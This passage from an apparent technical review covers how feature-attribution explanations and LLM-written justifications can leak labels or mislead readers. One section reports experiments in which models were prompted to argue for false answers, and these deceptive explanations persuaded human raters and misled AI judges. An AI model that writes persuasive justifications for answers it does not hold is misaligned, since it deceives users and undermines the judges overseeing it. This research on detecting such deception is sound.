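The difference between BASE-X and REAL-X is good evidence that joint training causes the problem. But REAL-X has an advantage on this test because its predictor and the evaluator learn the same task. A comparison by two radiologists avoids that advantage. They ranked the methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

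A selector can also reveal the value of a feature that it never shows. In a medical example from the same work, the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines which other test best predicts whether a patient will die. If a selector showed heart imaging when troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray when troponin is normal, the predictor could infer the troponin result from which test is visible. The explanation would then omit a measurement that matters for every patient.

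*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) calls this feature leakage, and finds that no existing method appears to meet its conditions for preventing both label and feature leakage. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that if a feature matters only through its category, a selector can omit the feature and still convey its category at least as often as the most common category occurs. For example, if 70% of patients had normal troponin, the selector could omit the result for all of them, so that a missing result meant "normal". The proof shows that this strategy exists, but training may not produce it.

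### Ordinary methods leak by omission

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM can leak the class even though they do not train a selector. It calls a method class-dependent if its attributions change with the class being explained. Any method that separates classes must have this property, and therefore risks leaking the class.

The risk is greatest when a developer explains the true label instead of the prediction. In one proof, one feature is a random value between 0 and 1, another is always 0.5, and the label is "yes" with a probability equal to their average. The method shows the random feature if it favours the true label, and otherwise shows the constant. Suppose the random feature is 0.1, which gives "yes" a probability of 30%, but the true label is "yes". The method hides the 0.1, and the constant alone suggests 50%. Across many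 cases, the selected features predict the labels better than the full input does. A method without access to the true label cannot achieve this on average.

Explaining the predicted class removes that average advantage, but a single explanation can still make the prediction look too certain. Another of their proofs uses two features: A, which is present in 80% of cases, and B, which is present in 50%. The predicted class has a probability of 100% when A is present without B, and 50% otherwise. The method shows A when A is present, and B's value when A is absent.

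| A | B | Shown | Probability from the whole input | Probability from the feature shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | A | 50% | 75% |
| Present | Absent | A | 100% | 75% |
| Absent | Present | B | 50% | 50% |
| Absent | Absent | B | 50% | 90% |

The explanation overstates the probability in two rows and understates it in another. Averaged over all cases, the probability is 74% from the features shown and 70% from the whole input. A small average bias like this can hide large errors in individual explanations.

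In text, leaving out one word can reverse the meaning of the rest. Jethani and colleagues imagine a patient whose hospital discharge note indicates a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation omits "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

### Keeping the probabilities of all classes

Their remedy is to choose evidence that leaves the probabilities of all the classes close to their original values. They call such methods distribution-aware. One of them, SHAP-KL, gives a selection S of input parts the value

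v(S) = −Σ p(c | x) log [p(c | x) / p(c | x_S)]

where the sum runs over all classes c, x is the whole input, and x_S is the input with only the selected parts visible. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. SHAP-KL then computes each part's Shapley value, which is the average change in v when that part joins the selection, over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

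For the review of the screen and battery, showing either remark alone has a value of −0.43. Showing both has a value of 0, and so does showing neither, because the classifier starts at 50%. Each remark therefore lowers the value by 0.43 if it comes first and raises it by 0.43 if it comes second, so both Shapley values are 0. SHAP-KL does not exaggerate either class here, but you can't tell from its scores that the review contains two strong remarks that cancel out.

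Ordinary SHAP, applied to the probability of "positive", assigns +0.38 to "lovely screen" and −0.38 to "hopeless battery". These numbers describe the review better, as long as the reader sees both. In this example, the harm comes from hiding the negative number, not from explaining only one class.

Jethani and colleagues compared ten methods on three medical tasks: detecting a heart conduction disorder in electrocardiograms (ECGs), grading diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and predicting readmission from discharge notes. They revealed a growing share of the highest-ranked features to a model trained on randomly masked inputs, and averaged the log-probability it gave the true label. On every task, many class-dependent methods explaining the true label scored better with some of the features revealed than with all of them. SHAP-KL and its faster version generally did not.

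The remedy helped on only some tasks when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class. Scores closer to 0 are better. SHAP-S and FastSHAP are the one-class counterparts of SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL.

| | ECGs | Retinas | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
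| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | |

The largest gain was for FastSHAP on the retinal images, where the geometric mean probability of the correct grade rose from 16% to 25%. On the discharge notes, both distribution-aware methods scored slightly worse than their counterparts. The score measures only how well the selected features predict the label, and Jethani and colleagues leave the effect on people's decisions to future work.

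### Making the best case for each class

One-sided evidence does not mislead a reader who asked for it and knows that it is one-sided. Someone who asks which words support "positive" should get "lovely screen". Jethani and colleagues accept that explaining one class is useful when the class stays the same for every input, as when chemists want to know which parts of molecules help to stop bacteria growing. They object that a reader who wants a fair picture also has to study the explanations for all the other classes, which they consider perhaps unrealistic. When there are only two classes, however, the reader has just one more list to read.

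Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, built a method that deliberately selects the strongest evidence for each class. For "positive", one generator selects words from positive reviews and another selects words from negative reviews. A discriminator sees only the selected words and estimates whether they came from a positive review. Training rewards both generators when the discriminator classifies their words as positive, and rewards the discriminator for telling the two sources apart. Another set of networks is trained the same way for "negative".

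The competition discourages codes. Suppose "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, while commas appear in 95% of both. If the generator for positive reviews selects commas, its opponent can select them just as often, and the discriminator cannot use them to tell the reviews apart. If the generator selects "excellent" instead, its opponent can match it in only 5% of reviews, because the word is absent from the rest. With equally many reviews of each kind, selecting "excellent" then makes a review 86% likely to be positive (0.30 / 0.35). Both generators therefore learn to select words that are more common in positive reviews. Chang and colleagues prove this for two classes, assuming that words occur independently.

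Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk saw only the selected words and guessed the review's sentiment. The table gives the share of guesses that matched the class the words were chosen to support.

| Reviews | Case for the true class | Case for the opposite class |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 85% | 68% |
| Beer, aroma | 81% | 59% |
| Beer, palate | 85% | 69% |
| Hotels, location | 83% | 53% |
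| Hotels, service | 93% | 56% |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 96% | 62% |

The case for the true class was more convincing every time, so readers who compare both cases should often be able to tell which is stronger. But workers shown the case for the opposite class still guessed the wrong sentiment more than half the time, even though the instructions warned them that the blocking might hide "not" in a phrase such as "not bad".

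Some of this evidence was also about the wrong subject. The method's evidence against one beer's appearance was "really light body like water", which the reviewer had written about how the beer felt in the mouth. For hotel cleanliness, only 13% of guesses about the subject of the evidence for the opposite case named cleanliness.

The selected words show what separates the labels in the training data, which may differ from what a particular classifier uses. To explain a classifier, Chang and colleagues suggest using its prediction as the label to choose which trained generator to run. This doesn't change what the generators learned in training, and Chang and colleagues did not test whether the words selected this way are faithful to the classifier.

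### Justifications that language models write

A written justification can leak the class by repeating it. "The review is positive because the customer was happy" lets anyone guess the answer without learning why the model gave it. *RORA* (2024) detects words that may leak the answer and trains an evaluation model to ignore them. *REV* (2022) describes an older measure, which computes how much justifications help a second model predict the answer. It scores leaking and non-leaking justifications separately, then averages the two scores with equal weight. If 80 leaking justifications raised accuracy by 40 points and 20 others raised it by 0, the plain average would be 32 points and the adjusted score 20.

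In *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) found that explanations generated by a language model encoded the answer.

A direct test of written justifications would have a model defend both the answer it chose and an answer it rejected, then ask readers which one it chose. Several experiments come close. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), GPT-3 completed both "This is true because..." and "This is false because..." for each news headline. Across 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people, the false explanations were more convincing than the honest ones. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues gathered 3,000 human ratings of how plausible the answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments written by language models raised the ratings when they supported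 an answer and lowered them when they opposed it, and 13,600 ratings from language models showed a similar pattern. A persuasive argument is therefore weak evidence that the model prefers the answer it defends.

Models that judge other models' answers have the same difficulty. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models 180 questions about images, each with an answer from GPT-5.4 mini (96 wrong, 84 right). The judges saw the image and the answer, with or without a justification, and decided whether to accept the answer.

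| | No justification | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Deliberately persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Justifications made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Judges accepted between 36% and 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible justification came with them, compared with 10% when the answers came with empty filler text. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, and rejected more wrong answers when they saw justifications.

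This experiment compares right and wrong answers that GPT-5.4 mini had itself chosen. A further set of 70 easy questions is closer to the case of rejected answers, because the researchers had the model deliberately give wrong answers and argue for them. Those arguments misled judges on questions they could answer correctly by themselves.

A model's stated reason for rejecting an alternative can also be tested by adding the fact it said was missing. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) used cases in which a model rejected a candidate because its profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death. Adding the missing fact to the profile changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57 across six models), which suggests that the stated reasons had some influence. However, the effect was not significantly larger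 than that of adding the same fact to an option the model had not mentioned, so it may not have been specific to the rejected candidate.

Explanations that look better to people may not be more faithful to the model. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to try to change their own prediction. Prompting them with a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence people chose, but less likely to change the prediction.

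### Whether showing both sides helps

Counter-evidence helps most when the one-sided explanation is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with a wrong explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 56% when they saw arguments for both verdicts on the same claims. Seeing both arguments lowered accuracy somewhat on claims where the one-sided explanation was correct, and overall it did not lead to significantly better accuracy than reading retrieved passages alone. An exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model's own guess was wrong.

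In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, people given contrastive explanations were about as likely to follow bad advice as people given one-sided ones. The researchers suggest this was because the alternative was even worse than the system's wrong recommendation, which made the recommendation look good by comparison.

Showing people the evidence itself may be safer than summarising it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants saw explanations that quoted relevant passages and described how these passages affected the system's verdict or certainty. They did not rely on incorrect advice more than people without explanations did, though the researchers warn that selective quotation could still be very persuasive.

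### Signs of one-sided evidence

The clearest warning sign is that the evidence looks equally convincing for every class. A user can check for this by requesting explanations for the main alternatives and running the classifier on each set of highlighted parts alone. If the probabilities of the explained classes add up to far more than 100%, as they did for the three birds, the method is finding support for whichever class the user asks about. The user can also compare the predicted class's probability on the highlighted parts with its probability on the whole input. A rise from 50% to 88% means that the explanation has left out something important. Masks can themselves disturb a classifier, so the comparison is fairer with a model trained on randomly masked inputs.

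An explanation is also suspect if its highlights all point the same way when the prediction was close, or if it appears without the predicted probability. In text, a nearby word such as "not" or "denies" may reverse a highlight's meaning. Highlights about a different subject, such as a beer's texture in an explanation of its appearance, suggest that the method had little relevant material for that class.

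When the choice of highlights acts as a code for the class, the highlighted parts themselves convince nobody. A machine reader that can identify the class from a comma or a single pixel is probably relying on such a code. If so, accuracy should collapse when an evaluator trained on random selections replaces that reader. For a written justification, the user can ask the model to defend the answer it rejected. If that defence is just as persuasive, the original justification is weak evidence of why the model made its choice.
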